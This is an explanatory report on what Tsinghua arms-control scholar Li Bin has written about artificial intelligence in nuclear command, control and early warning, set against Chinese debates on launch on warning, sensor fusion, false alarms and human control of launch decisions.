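# Li Bin on artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and early warning

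## Who Li Bin is and what he has said about AI in nuclear systems

Li Bin (李彬) is a Chinese physicist and arms control scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He writes about China's nuclear policy and its nuclear relations with the United States, including how large an arsenal a country needs to deter an attack, how missile defence affects a small nuclear force, and how nuclear powers misread one another. These subjects bear on the newer question of what happens when artificial intelligence (AI) is used in the systems that detect a missile attack and carry a leader's orders to the nuclear forces. A search of the open web found only one sentence in which Li mentions AI. It dates from 2020 and does not refer to those systems.

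### A physicist in arms control

Li began his arms control career inside China's nuclear weapons establishment. According to Nautilus Institute's *Li Bin* (2001), a biography written for a workshop on nuclear policy, he took two physics degrees at Peking University. In 1990 he entered the graduate school of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons, to study arms control. There he worked on the technical side of limiting laser weapons for missile defence. After his doctorate in 1993 he joined the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics and began working on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, the agreement to end all nuclear test explosions. He then spent a year on a fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, partly to train in international relations, and a year at Princeton. When the last round of test ban talks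 began in Geneva in late July 1996, China sent him as a technical adviser to its negotiating team.

After returning to the institute, he set up and directed a division to study the technical aspects of arms control. He left in 1999 to found a small research centre with money from the Ploughshares Fund, an American foundation, and by 2001 he was moving to Tsinghua. *Li Bin (China)*, a profile by the scientists' disarmament movement Pugwash, describes him as head of the university's Arms Control Program. *Li Bin*, from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, dates his book *Arms Control Theories and Analysis* to 2007.

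He was also a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Carnegie Endowment's *Li Bin* says he has left. CISS's *LI Bin*, on the website of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, still lists a post at the joint Carnegie–Tsinghua centre, but Carnegie's profile is presumably more reliable about its own staff. These profiles show him only in academic and think tank posts since 1999, so his views are well informed but not official.

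### From the sensor to the order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, rules, sensors and links through which a state decides on nuclear use and sends the order. An NC3 system has two competing jobs, which are to deliver a genuine order even during an attack and to prevent anything else, such as a technical fault, a forged message or a rogue officer, from causing a launch.

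Early warning means detecting a missile attack before the warheads land. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missiles later in their flight. The Russian contributors to *Entanglement* (2017), a Carnegie Endowment volume to which Li also contributed, write that in their country's system the satellites give the first alarm, which starts the launch sequence. They write that Russia would probably not launch until the radars had confirmed the attack or been destroyed.

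Early-warning equipment often serves other purposes too. Acton, Zhao and Li (2018), in *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear Entanglement*, point out that American early-warning satellites and radars also trigger defences against conventional missiles, and that Russian radars track objects in space.

Much less is public about China. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, notes that official Chinese documents offer principles but few operational details, so most of what outsiders know comes from secondary sources. One of these, a study for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute, places nuclear authority with the Central Military Commission, China's top military body. According to the study, orders in a nuclear campaign would most likely go directly from the commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint command that runs conventional campaigns.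 The study also describes how staff at joint theatre command posts would collect and analyse data from a growing network of radars and warning satellites.

A state can respond to a warning in two ways. Launch on warning, which Chinese sources call "early warning counterstrike", means retaliating after detecting an attack and before it lands. A second strike means retaliating later, with forces that have survived the attack. The choice depends largely on where a country keeps its missiles. Russia keeps most of its striking power in silos, which an attacker can target in advance, and the Russian contributors to *Entanglement* conclude that it therefore relies on launch on warning much more than the United States does.

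China built its nuclear force around the second strike. In his general writing on nuclear competition, Li traces this idea to the first leaders of the People's Republic (*The Revival of Nuclear Competition in an Altered Geopolitical Context*, 2020). They accepted that a surprise attack and missile defences would probably eliminate most of China's weapons, but believed the few that survived would be enough to deter an attack. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary in the 1960s, had set the requirement for deterrence at a few hundred surviving weapons.

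The expected number of warheads that reach their targets is the total number of warheads multiplied by the share that survives the first strike and the share of those that gets past missile defence. Li cites an estimate of 280 Chinese warheads, a figure that has since risen considerably. If, purely for illustration, one in twenty survives and half of those get through, seven reach their targets. If the attacker becomes better at finding missiles and only one in a hundred survives, the expected number drops to between one and two. Li says the weakness of the Chinese criterion is that it has no redundancy, so a rival may come to think that "a bit more effort" would reduce the number to zero. He concludes that China needs some margin, but far less than parity with the United States.

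No first use is China's declared policy of never being the first to use nuclear weapons. Saalman finds that two government white papers from 2025 repeat the pledge. Li sees it as a real constraint that rules out some choices in developing and deploying weapons and keeps China from using nuclear threats to get its way in a conventional conflict. Acton and colleagues report that almost all Chinese analysts trust the pledge, while foreign officials and experts are more sceptical. Launch on warning does not formally break the pledge if the warning is true, because the other side has already fired.

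Strategic stability is a condition in which neither side has reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. Between China and the United States, even the phrase is contentious, because it implies that each can deter the other. Li recalls that the Obama administration tried and failed to use the phrase to settle whether Washington should recognise China's deterrent. American strategists continued to treat that deterrent as less than reliable.

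### Where AI could enter

In *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, Su and Yuan (2023) translated and sorted writing on the subject by Chinese experts, some of them military officers. These experts propose using AI across the whole chain from sensor to launcher.

Software would sort sensor data too plentiful for analysts to get through in time. Machine learning could compare intelligence from different sources, so that the military recognises an attack faster and more reliably, and could predict where an opponent may deploy its nuclear weapons. Auxiliary decision-making systems would analyse the situation for commanders and forecast an opponent's moves. In writing on military command more broadly, the experts also describe systems that simulate both sides' forces and assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, which comes close to proposing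 options. AI could also protect the communication links that carry orders against jamming and cyberattack, and repair the network after damage.

One text discusses the weapon itself as well as the decision, and considers launchers with more autonomy. It describes them as technically achievable and identifies the obstacles as reliability, law, public morality and the military's own trust in them. Su and Yuan find that the experts generally agree that at the strategic level AI should only assist.

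Much of that literature describes possibilities, and one author notes that the main nuclear powers had not yet openly promoted AI in their nuclear combat systems. Since then, Saalman's survey of February 2026 has listed Chinese radars and early-warning platforms among the equipment with AI functions for situational awareness and decision-making. Her evidence is mostly technical, media and industry reports, which are better at showing that a function exists than how far officers rely on it. A Jamestown Foundation analysis of the Chinese debate argues that as Beijing develops its early warning towards launch on warning, it has more reason to let AI process the data that inform a decision on nuclear use.

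Some Chinese specialists already assume that AI will be used in these systems. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua security centre, calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 "unrealistic" in his essay for Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* He proposes that the Chinese and U.S. governments divide nuclear systems into separate deployment and decision steps, look for the risks at each step, and agree on red lines.

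Researchers disagree about whether all this makes war more or less likely. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) lists dangers raised by a growing number of studies, including miscalculation by machines, accidents, the speed of AI-enabled warfare and the loss of points at which people can stop an escalation. Saalman cites a more optimistic 2018 paper from the Tsinghua centre, in which Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that where nuclear states distrust each other, better reconnaissance gives their leaders more credible information. They also thought that a country could offset some of the danger by hardening its silos.

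The opposite worry is about an attacker's use of AI outside the chain. Several of the writers in Su and Yuan's survey fear that AI will let an advanced state find and destroy mobile or hidden launchers, weakening the other side's second-strike capability. Their argument resembles Li's worry about China's thin margin, but he describes that worry in terms of missile defence and conventional strikes, not AI.

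### What Li has said about AI

The only entry in the dated list of Li's statements on AI is the spring 2020 essay on nuclear competition discussed above. In it, Li names AI, along with space and cyber technology, among the non-nuclear technologies that now carry more strategic weight and "complicate the nuclear calculation". The essay appeared in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, whose profile of Li identifies him as the Tsinghua professor.

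The remark comes at the end of a passage on three recent changes in world politics. Li spends a couple of paragraphs each on the rising cost of expanding a country's power and on American policy on great-power competition, but only this sentence on technology. Three pages later, he names four factors that could change the nuclear order. His examples of non-nuclear technology there are space and cyber, and he doesn't mention AI.

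The sentence does not mention NC3 or whether AI would make a nuclear force safer or more exposed. Because so much of the essay depends on how many warheads would survive an attack, "the nuclear calculation" may well refer to estimating that number, with new technologies making the result harder to predict. This is only one reading, and the wording would fit a point about warning or an arms race just as well.

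His other work adds little on this subject. His 2018 article with Acton and Zhao does not mention AI, although it is about the danger that new technology poses to nuclear forces and their command systems. The three worry most about anti-space weapons, missile defences, cyber weapons and precise conventional munitions. In an earlier piece in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, Li (2015) discusses changes in Chinese nuclear policy and finds the most obvious ones in transparency and nonproliferation.

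The searches behind this list covered the general web in Chinese and English, Wikipedia and, once, the news. They did not include separate searches of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Arms Control Today*, *Science & Global Security*, the Pugwash papers or Chinese journals. This gap matters because Carnegie's profile lists the first three among the places where Li has published. He may have written about AI there, or discussed it in an interview that a general search would miss. Searching is also harder because he shares his name, in Latin letters, with a diplomat, a footballer and the founder of the electric car company NIO.

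The views of people who work near Li are not evidence of his own. The Tsinghua security centre, where Li is a non-resident fellow, has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. Five other people, including Sun, wrote the centre's June 2026 report. The guests on its July 2026 podcast episode, CISS's *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), were Lu Chuanying of Tongji University and Yasmin Afina of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026), a Reuters story, covers proposals by two participants in the talks, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, and does not mention Li.

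For these reasons, this report treats only the 2020 sentence as Li's view of AI. It cites the work in which he made each of his general arguments about nuclear weapons, and it attributes arguments about AI to whoever made them. Where his nuclear reasoning seems to apply to a question about AI but nobody has yet applied it, the report labels the conclusion as an inference, which he may or may not share.

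## False alarms and the time left to decide

In his 2011 paper *China's Potential to Contribute to Multilateral Nuclear Disarmament*, Li argued for low readiness on the grounds that China's nuclear weapons are mainly for resisting nuclear coercion, meaning threats intended to make China yield. Most nuclear states, he wrote, plan to deter a nuclear attack. They value high readiness, despite the high risk of a nuclear accident, because weapons that are ready to launch are more likely to be part of a retaliation. Li considers coercion a much more realistic danger than an attack, because the taboo against using nuclear weapons restrains every government. To resist a threat, a country has to show that it can retaliate, but its force does not have to be large or constantly on alert. He suggested that China promise to keep its weapons off alert in exchange for deeper American and Russian cuts.

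In his 2015 article on Chinese nuclear thinking, Li gave a second reason for China's low alert level, which is that the Chinese idea of security, *anquan*, includes safety from accidents as well as security against attack. A higher alert level might strengthen deterrence, but it would also make an accidental launch more likely. In *Why a substantive and verifiable no-first-use treaty for nuclear weapons is possible*, Li (2024) listed launch readiness among the things that may make other states suspect a plan to strike first. He thinks treaty talks would give those states a place to raise such suspicions.

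The term "launch on warning" doesn't appear in any of these passages. Applying them to launch on warning requires only a small inference, because a country can't launch within minutes unless its weapons are ready.

### What a country gains by waiting

A country that plans to retaliate after an attack has landed has time to doubt a warning. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Modernizing Without Destabilizing* (2020), China might wait days or weeks before responding. In that time its leaders could confirm that the attack had happened and work out who launched it and how large it was. Under launch on warning they would have several minutes, which might not be enough to verify the alarm. Early warning would still help a country that waits, by giving it time to move its launchers or intercept missiles. But a false alarm might lead only to an unnecessary evacuation, and the country could still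 retaliate after a missed attack as long as enough weapons survived. Li puts that number at about 100 in his introduction to *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016), a book he edited with Tong Zhao, citing the classic theory of deterrence.

In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li concluded that China's truck-mounted DF-31 missiles might not survive a nuclear attack by an arsenal as large as the American one. He also doubted that a proposed system of American radar satellites could track them persistently. Li and his Tsinghua colleague Wu Riqiang returned to such satellites in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China* (2024). They explain that radar could in principle follow a launcher in real time, even when cloud or darkness hides it from other sensors. Designs from around 2000 called for about twenty satellites, each tracking a launcher for more than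 ten minutes before handing it over to the next. The United States has not managed to deploy such a system but has renewed its efforts.

In the same article, Li and Wu write that AI gives the United States new ways to hunt submarines with unmanned vessels, one of which can operate for three months without human intervention. They say these upgrades put the survival of China's submarine-launched missiles under new pressure, and in their conclusion they again name AI as a technology to watch. Li's 2020 remark is therefore not his only published mention of AI. The 2024 passage is about finding submarines, not warning or command, but it matters here because a country that doubts its submarines will survive has more reason to launch early.

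### Whether China can still wait

China is building much of what it would need to launch sooner. In *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the U.S. Department of Defense reports that China probably launched two more infrared warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. China also operates several large radars that detect missiles thousands of kilometres away. In December 2024 the Chinese military fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, as an early warning counterstrike would require. The department believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, very likely for such a counterstrike. The argument for waiting is weaker for these missiles than for those on trucks or submarines, because silos can't be hidden.

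Chinese military textbooks have moved in the same direction. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* says that China could launch before enemy warheads land, provided it has confirmed a nuclear attack. The 2020 edition stresses rapid response and high alert for land-based missiles and contains very little about false alarms, according to *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026).

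In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) are not convinced that China has changed its posture. They think the new equipment could just as well let China disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis without launching on warning. In commercial satellite images, they found no widespread loading of the silos, although they may have missed it. They believe that China still stores nearly all its warheads away from the launchers, and that Xi Jinping's purge of senior officers makes him unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times.

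The best test of whether China is ready to launch on warning may be whether its warheads are in storage or mounted on missiles. The Institute of Chinese Studies (2020), a research centre in Delhi, lists three requirements for launch on warning: weapons on alert with their warheads mounted, an early warning system and an excellent command and communications network (NC3). Satellites and radars meet only the second. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's count of more than 600 Chinese warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos, but China may have built those warheads without mounting them.

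Li's 2016 introduction suggests another possible motive for building the system. He says that China fears falling behind in military technology and often develops a weapon just to master it. China did this with the neutron bomb, which it never deployed. That fear could explain Chinese research on early warning, but it explains the satellites already in orbit less well.

China's official policy still favours waiting. A Foreign Ministry official criticised launch on warning in October 2019, as the Union of Concerned Scientists reported in *China Rejects Policy of Nuclear Launch on Warning of an Incoming Attack*. In April 2026 the government told a conference on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty that its forces keep a "moderate" level of alert, which the Central Military Commission raises when the country is under nuclear threat. Analysts cited by Kristensen and colleagues describe six stages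 between everyday readiness and the formal launch order.

The case for waiting therefore still looks sound in peacetime and for missiles that can be hidden. It is weaker for missiles in silos and weakest in a crisis. If China mounts its warheads as it moves up the alert stages, it will become able to launch on warning just when tension is highest.

### Where the minutes go

According to the Institute of Chinese Studies, a country that launches on warning has 15 to 30 minutes between detection and impact. Missiles launched from nearby submarines generally arrive sooner. In a paper summarised in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China & Nuclear Arms Control* (2009), Li and Nie Hongzhen noted that the United States had moved submarine-launched missiles carrying about 1,000 warheads to Pacific bases, much closer to their targets in China.

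The chain starts with China's warning satellites, which can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch. Analysts or software then have to determine whether the signal is a missile and whether it is heading for China. An alert goes to a command centre within three to four minutes, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. Radars probably corroborate the alert later and add data on the missile's path. Someone has to combine the readings and report to the leaders, who confer and decide. The order then goes to the launch crews, who need time to carry it out.

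If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, about 26 minutes remain when the alert goes out. Carnegie Endowment (2015) estimates that, given the time needed to execute a launch order, China's leaders would have at most about 15 minutes to decide. If the flight takes 15 minutes, about 11 minutes remain after the alert for everything else, including the radar check. Leaders may also lack information that faster processing can't supply, such as whether the warheads are nuclear, or whether the target is China's nuclear missiles or something next to them. If they launched and the attack turned out to be conventional, China would have broken its no-first-use pledge.

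AI could speed up the early steps. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that a model can recognise patterns faster than a person, which could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. Some Chinese experts in the Jamestown Foundation's 2025 survey of the debate agree, because they expect AI to separate real warnings from false ones. War on the Rocks notes that General Anthony Cotton also promoted AI for faster data processing when he was commander of U.S. Strategic Command, but it warns that current models can confidently produce false information.

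The timings above limit how much time AI can save at the start of the chain. If detection takes 90 seconds and the alert goes out after four minutes, instant classification would save two and a half minutes at most. AI might save more time later, when the data are combined, but the missile's flight time would stay the same.

Leaders may lose the time that AI saves them if it also changes their country's nuclear posture. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that fear of being left behind in AI may push a state towards launch on warning. If a government abandons delayed retaliation because it has good software, its leaders will gain a few minutes of processing time but lose days of deliberation. For China, the loss seems much larger than the gain. This is a good reason to judge the risks of AI within a country's wider nuclear posture, as *Artificial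 Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) advises. The same software error is far more dangerous in a force that launches on warning.

### How far to trust an alarm

The following numbers are this report's own illustration and do not describe any real system. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. In a million days there will be about one real attack and 100 false alarms, so an alarm means a real attack only about 1% of the time. The general formula is:

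chance that an alarm is real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the daily chance of an attack, d is the share of attacks the sensor detects, and f is the daily chance of a false alarm when there is no attack.

If a second sensor of the same quality is added and its errors are independent of the first's, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, so an alarm from both is about 99% likely to be real. This is the reasoning behind dual phenomenology, the rule that two physically different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack before a response. The United States relies mainly on infrared satellites and radar for this. In this example, requiring both alarms raises the share of missed attacks from 1% to about 2%, because either sensor can fail to detect one.

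The benefit depends heavily on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. If a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms also appear in the second, perhaps because the sensors share faulty software, an alarm from both is real only about 9% of the time.

Leaders' expectations also affect how they interpret an alarm. If a crisis has already convinced them that the daily chance of attack is one in 1,000, a single alarm will make an attack seem about 91% likely, even though the sensor is no better than before. But if the true daily chance is still one in a million, the alarm is about 99% likely to be false. This is why it would be risky for China to become able to launch on warning only in a crisis. Under delayed retaliation, leaders can wait for explosions, which are much better evidence than any alarm.

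In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack at its highest level of confidence. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as a missile, as the Irregular Warfare Center recounts. A high confidence score offers little protection against a false alarm when both rest on the same faulty data. In 2021 a writer in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, cited this incident and a 1980 false alarm as reasons not to automate nuclear retaliation.

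### What Chinese publications reveal

Chinese technical writers seem to worry more about missed attacks than false alarms. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. It found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, were mainly trying to solve the problem of missed attacks. That priority makes sense for a country with a small force, but it affects how the country would design its warning system. In the illustration, accepting an alarm from either sensor would cut missed attacks to one in 10,000, but it would also double the false alarms, and only about one alarm in 200 would be real.

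In their own study, published by the Jamestown Foundation in April 2026, Richter and Tom argue that China's early warning counterstrike posture "likely lacks dual phenomenology safeguards". China has both kinds of sensor, so the problem is how their data are handled. Chinese researchers, some linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang, want to fuse readings from several sensors into a single result, often with machine learning. Fusion can reduce noise and keep the system working if one sensor fails. But an officer who receives only the fused result may be unable to check whether the satellite and the radar each detected an attack. A flaw in the fusion software could also corrupt the evidence from both, the kind of shared error that reduced 99% to 9% in the example.

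Some Chinese experts see AI as a way to reduce false alarms without slowing the response. Others in the Jamestown Foundation's 2025 survey point out that the nuclear field has little good training data, and that an adversary could mislead a model by deliberately showing or hiding information. The lack of data looks especially hard to fix, since nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack.

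Richter and Tom found mostly technical proposals for reducing false alarms. One is to combine several scans before confirming a target, and others involve studying what causes false signals in infrared satellites. Richter and Tom also report that a research director in the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles, won praise for removing security measures that slowed command. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel at Tsinghua's security centre, is a partial exception to this emphasis on speed. He argued in 2024 that higher readiness among the major powers would make false alarms more likely, which is close to Li's point about accidents.

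All of this is inference about secret practice from open publications, and a radar journal is unlikely to publish the rules for confirming an attack before China launches. Richter and Tom concede that they can't judge with high confidence whether China has a two-sensor rule, and that fusing sensor data does not rule one out. Their evidence shows that Chinese researchers want faster, fused warning, but it is too weak to support the claim that China "likely lacks" such a rule. They name three things that would suggest China has one: evidence that fused results only advise the people assessing an attack, separate algorithms for each type of sensor, and more discussion of false alarms among China's leaders.

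## Judging an adversary's intentions and keeping the decision with people

Outsiders who infer China's launch rules from radar journals may misread what they find, and Chinese analysts have the same problem with American programmes. In his 2015 article on Chinese nuclear thinking, Li attributed part of the problem to words that the two countries' experts use differently.

American experts distinguish deterrence, which makes an adversary refrain from acting, from compellence, which makes it act. The usual Chinese translation of "deterrence", *weishe*, means coercion, and Li says this is not a translator's mistake. If a country attacks its neighbour with conventional forces and then relies on its nuclear weapons to discourage a counterattack, the second step looks like deterrence, but the whole sequence is compellence. Chinese experts therefore doubt that anyone can separate the two in a small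 conflict or one that is escalating.

The term "arms race" causes similar misunderstanding. Americans usually mean a competition in which each side arms because it fears the other, while Chinese speakers mean a contest for world dominance. When Beijing promises to stay out of an arms race, it rules out a huge arsenal built for dominance, but not more missiles in response to American missile defences. An American who hears the promise and then counts new silos may well conclude that China has broken its word.

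Li also writes that American analysts look for an enemy with the capability and intention to do harm, while Chinese analysts look for a dangerous situation, such as falling behind in technology. As a result, Li says, Chinese experts worry that American military projects will lead to scientific breakthroughs, and American experts worry that Chinese projects will end in deployed weapons. Li warns that both groups may overreact.

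Research on AI could easily produce the same two fears, although Li does not make that connection. Richter and Tom treat Chinese papers on fused warning data as clues to how China would launch. Li's reasoning suggests that some of that work may only be an attempt to keep up. This is hard to test, because a laboratory publishes much the same papers whether it only wants to master a technique or plans to deploy it.

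### What a radar in South Korea could see

Li examined one such dispute in detail. In July 2016 the United States and South Korea agreed to deploy THAAD, an American system that intercepts missiles at high altitude. China objected mainly to its radar, and Li (2016) explained why in *The Security Dilemma and THAAD Deployment in the ROK*.

A warhead is usually a cone with a smooth nose and sides, which reflect little radar energy forwards. The back has uneven surfaces and reflects much more. Engineers call the amount of reflection the radar cross-section. In the standard radar equation, with everything else equal, detection range grows with its fourth root:

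range ∝ (radar cross-section)^(1/4)

Li argued that people who placed north-eastern China at the edge of the range of a radar in South Korea had used the small radar cross-section of a warhead's front, although the radar would detect Chinese warheads from behind. If, for illustration, the back of a warhead had 100 times the cross-section of the front, the radar would detect it from about 3.2 times as far away.

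He described two ways this could hurt China. When China test-fires missiles from the north-east towards the west, the radar could show how the backs of warheads differ from the backs of decoys. In a war, it could detect a missile flying from central China towards the United States early and send its path to the American missile defence system, giving the interceptors more time and more attempts to hit it.

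In *The Underappreciated Risks of Entanglement*, their chapter in the 2017 Carnegie volume, Zhao and Li report that the United States expected THAAD to have at most a marginal effect, because China has advanced countermeasures against missile defence. Most American experts dismissed the Chinese concerns as unfounded or as political exaggeration. Chinese experts argued that THAAD is mostly useful against missiles with ranges above 1,000 kilometres. Since the Korean Peninsula is only about 900 kilometres long, they concluded that the real target must be China.

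That conclusion infers a hostile intention from a disputed capability. Li's 2016 article is more careful. He wrote that neither South Korea nor China meant to threaten the other, and called the dispute a security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to protect itself makes another feel less safe. He wrote that China might start testing missiles towards the East China Sea to hide the backs of its warheads, which would alarm South Korea. He proposed that South Korea guide the interceptors with its Green Pine radar or a similar one, which he thought would work just as well against North Korean missiles without reaching so far into China.

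The disagreement could matter a great deal in a war. According to Zhao and Li, the retired Chinese general Yin Zhuo suggested that China consider striking THAAD as its first move in a conflict with the United States. Beijing would see such a strike as restoring its deterrent. Washington and Seoul, which do not believe THAAD's radar threatens China, would probably see it as an extreme provocation.

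### How AI could make misreading worse

In the dispute over THAAD, both sides could at least argue about the radar's beam, angle and range. Outsiders can measure much less about AI software. A satellite photograph can show where a radar is and which way it faces, but not whether a program in a command centre sorts data or recommends a launch. An update could also change the program's role without any visible sign.

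Li and six co-authors examine cyber threats to NC3 in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021). The paper also discusses AI inside warning and command systems, so Li's published work on the subject goes beyond his 2020 sentence and the 2024 passage on submarines. The seven expect AI to complicate systems that few people fully understand already, and to make them harder for both their own operators and adversaries to understand. They also think AI will make it more likely that a malfunction or human error is mistaken for a cyberattack or sets off a false warning of incoming missiles.

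They describe how the danger could reinforce itself. A state that loses confidence in its NC3 may feel pressure to compensate by bringing AI into analysis and decision-making, or by giving local commanders advance authority to launch. They rely on scenarios, not tests of any system, and do not estimate how much risk AI adds. Chinese and American teams went through the text word by word, so it is better evidence of what Li would agree to than of what he would write alone.

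A state may also misjudge its rival because its models have learned from poor data. Besides the shortage of training data, Chinese experts quoted by Su and Yuan point to a lack of labels showing which past judgements were correct. They add that AI is far worse than people at telling a real situation from a fake one when information is incomplete. One author proposes collecting training data from online war games. But players' moves reflect how they expect an enemy to behave, and the enemy may behave differently.

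Training a model on a country's own analysis would carry a similar risk. A model trained on Chinese writing about THAAD might learn that the radar targets China, while one trained on American writing might learn that Chinese complaints are political. Leaders in either country could then get their own side's assumptions back as if they were an independent finding.

Deception is a further danger. According to one text in the survey, an opponent or a third party may contaminate training data so that an intelligence system misclassifies its inputs. Another author worries about algorithms and political bots that spread false information and send decision-makers the wrong signals.

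Hackers have already used this kind of deception outside the nuclear field. Perkovich and colleagues write that the hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics reportedly planted forged traces of North Korean malware. Investigators eventually traced the attack to Russian actors. In a nuclear crisis, leaders might have to act before investigators could identify the attacker.

### The case for human control

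Li comes closest to an argument for human judgement when he writes about submarines. He and Zhao argue that an unmanned underwater vehicle might behave more aggressively towards Chinese submarines than a crewed one would. A submarine commander is likely to be more experienced than the vehicle's controller, and has a much stronger reason not to endanger the ship and its crew. Unmanned vessels are also less able to signal or clarify what they are doing. When China seized an American underwater vehicle in December 2016, Chinese reports implied that it had seemed to threaten China's missile submarines.

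This argument is about caution at sea, and it applies only loosely to a leader deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. The 2021 joint paper is closer to the question of launch authority. It suggests that only the leaders who could authorise nuclear use should be able to order an attack, including a cyberattack, on another country's NC3. But that proposal is about cyber operations, and neither passage includes a requirement that people always make the launch decision.

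Other Chinese writers argue for human control more directly. Some of those in Su and Yuan's survey doubt that AI is as good as a person at distinguishing a threat from a system anomaly, as Petrov did in 1983. Others argue that an autonomous weapon can't answer for an unlawful attack because it has no moral sense and no legal personality. They were discussing autonomous weapons in general, but the argument seems even stronger for nuclear ones.

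A person can also ask why an enemy would attack today and whether the political situation makes an attack plausible. This judgment is probably the most valuable human contribution to early warning, but it is least reliable in a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack.

Su and Yuan found general agreement that AI should be limited to an assisting role. This agreement seems to extend to the future, with people keeping the authority to make the final decision even if AI advances rapidly. Their survey is a selection of translated writings rather than a poll, and it shows unofficial opinion. The closest official text they discuss is China's 2021 position paper on military AI. It says that relevant weapon systems must be under human control and that people must be able to suspend them at any time, but it does not explicitly mention nuclear command.

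The two governments addressed nuclear weapons directly on 16 November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). France, Britain and the United States had earlier taken a similar position in a joint document.

Those words cover the decision to use nuclear weapons. They do not mention the software that detects an attack, estimates its size or drafts the options. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), an American general, reads the agreement somewhat more broadly, to mean that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch. Execution comes after the decision, so a government could accept the Lima sentence and still automate some of the steps that follow an order.

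Countries also have no settled wording for the human role. SIPRI (2026) tries to identify where China, India and the United States may apply "meaningful control", "human judgement" or "human control", but relies partly on technical and media reports because official policy is unclear. A state could use any of these phrases sincerely and its rival could still understand it differently, much as Li found with "deterrence".

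### When a person only approves

Keeping a person in the chain may achieve little if that person simply accepts the machine's output, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. An officer with full authority to reject an alarm may still rarely do so, because the system is usually correct, the evidence is hard to inspect and time is short.

Independent review makes a large difference with the warning sensor in the earlier illustration, which produced about 100 false alarms for every real attack. Suppose an officer reviews every alarm and always passes on the real one. An officer who examines the evidence independently might reject 90 of the false alarms, so that about one in 11 of the alarms reaching the leaders is real. An officer who nearly always trusts the machine might reject only five, so that about one in 96 is real, hardly better than the one in 101 with no officer. In both cases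 a government could truthfully say that a person had approved every warning.

Some planned systems would make independent checking harder. One Chinese author in Su and Yuan's survey describes Deep Green, an American decision aid whose software was to generate several plans so that a commander could choose the best one without having to worry about the details. The aim was to speed up decisions by automating much of the calculation and forecasting that staff officers do. Deep Green was meant for conventional warfare, but in a nuclear system with the same design, the leader would make the final choice only from options the software had generated.

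A reasonable reply is that leaders have strong reasons to distrust a machine on a question this important. Another author in the survey expects people to disbelieve an AI system that issues an instruction without explaining it. The Chinese chain of command might add to this caution. Zhao and Li think the authority to use nuclear weapons most likely belongs to a group of top political leaders who decide together. They also describe Chinese commanders as inclined to avoid risks when they lack clear guidance from above.

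This makes it unlikely that Chinese leaders would let software launch nuclear weapons, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would accept the software's description of an attack. A group offers little extra protection if all its members look at the same fused result. People who distrust that result also need time to act on their doubts. Citing open research, Zhao and Li say that staff at the American warning centre have only two or three minutes to evaluate and confirm the first signs of an attack.

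*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists meaningful human control first among its five principles. For early warning, this seems to require at least that officers can see the satellite and radar readings separately and can reject an alarm without ruining their careers. It also requires time. Li's older argument for low alert is probably more useful here than anything he has written about AI, because a government that waits for an attack to land can check whether the machine's warning was right.

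### What talks could settle

Li argued for dialogue in a chapter of *Taking Stock*, edited by Roberts (2020), a volume from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In 2020 the United States repeatedly invited China to join its talks with Russia on New START, the treaty that then limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. China refused. Li took the refusal as a signal that China did not want a Cold War arms race, and he regretted that the United States and China were communicating through "big diplomatic gestures". He wrote that the treaty's counting rules could not apply to China's force and that American experts had not agreed on new ones. He thought specialists should have discussed this before the United States invited China.

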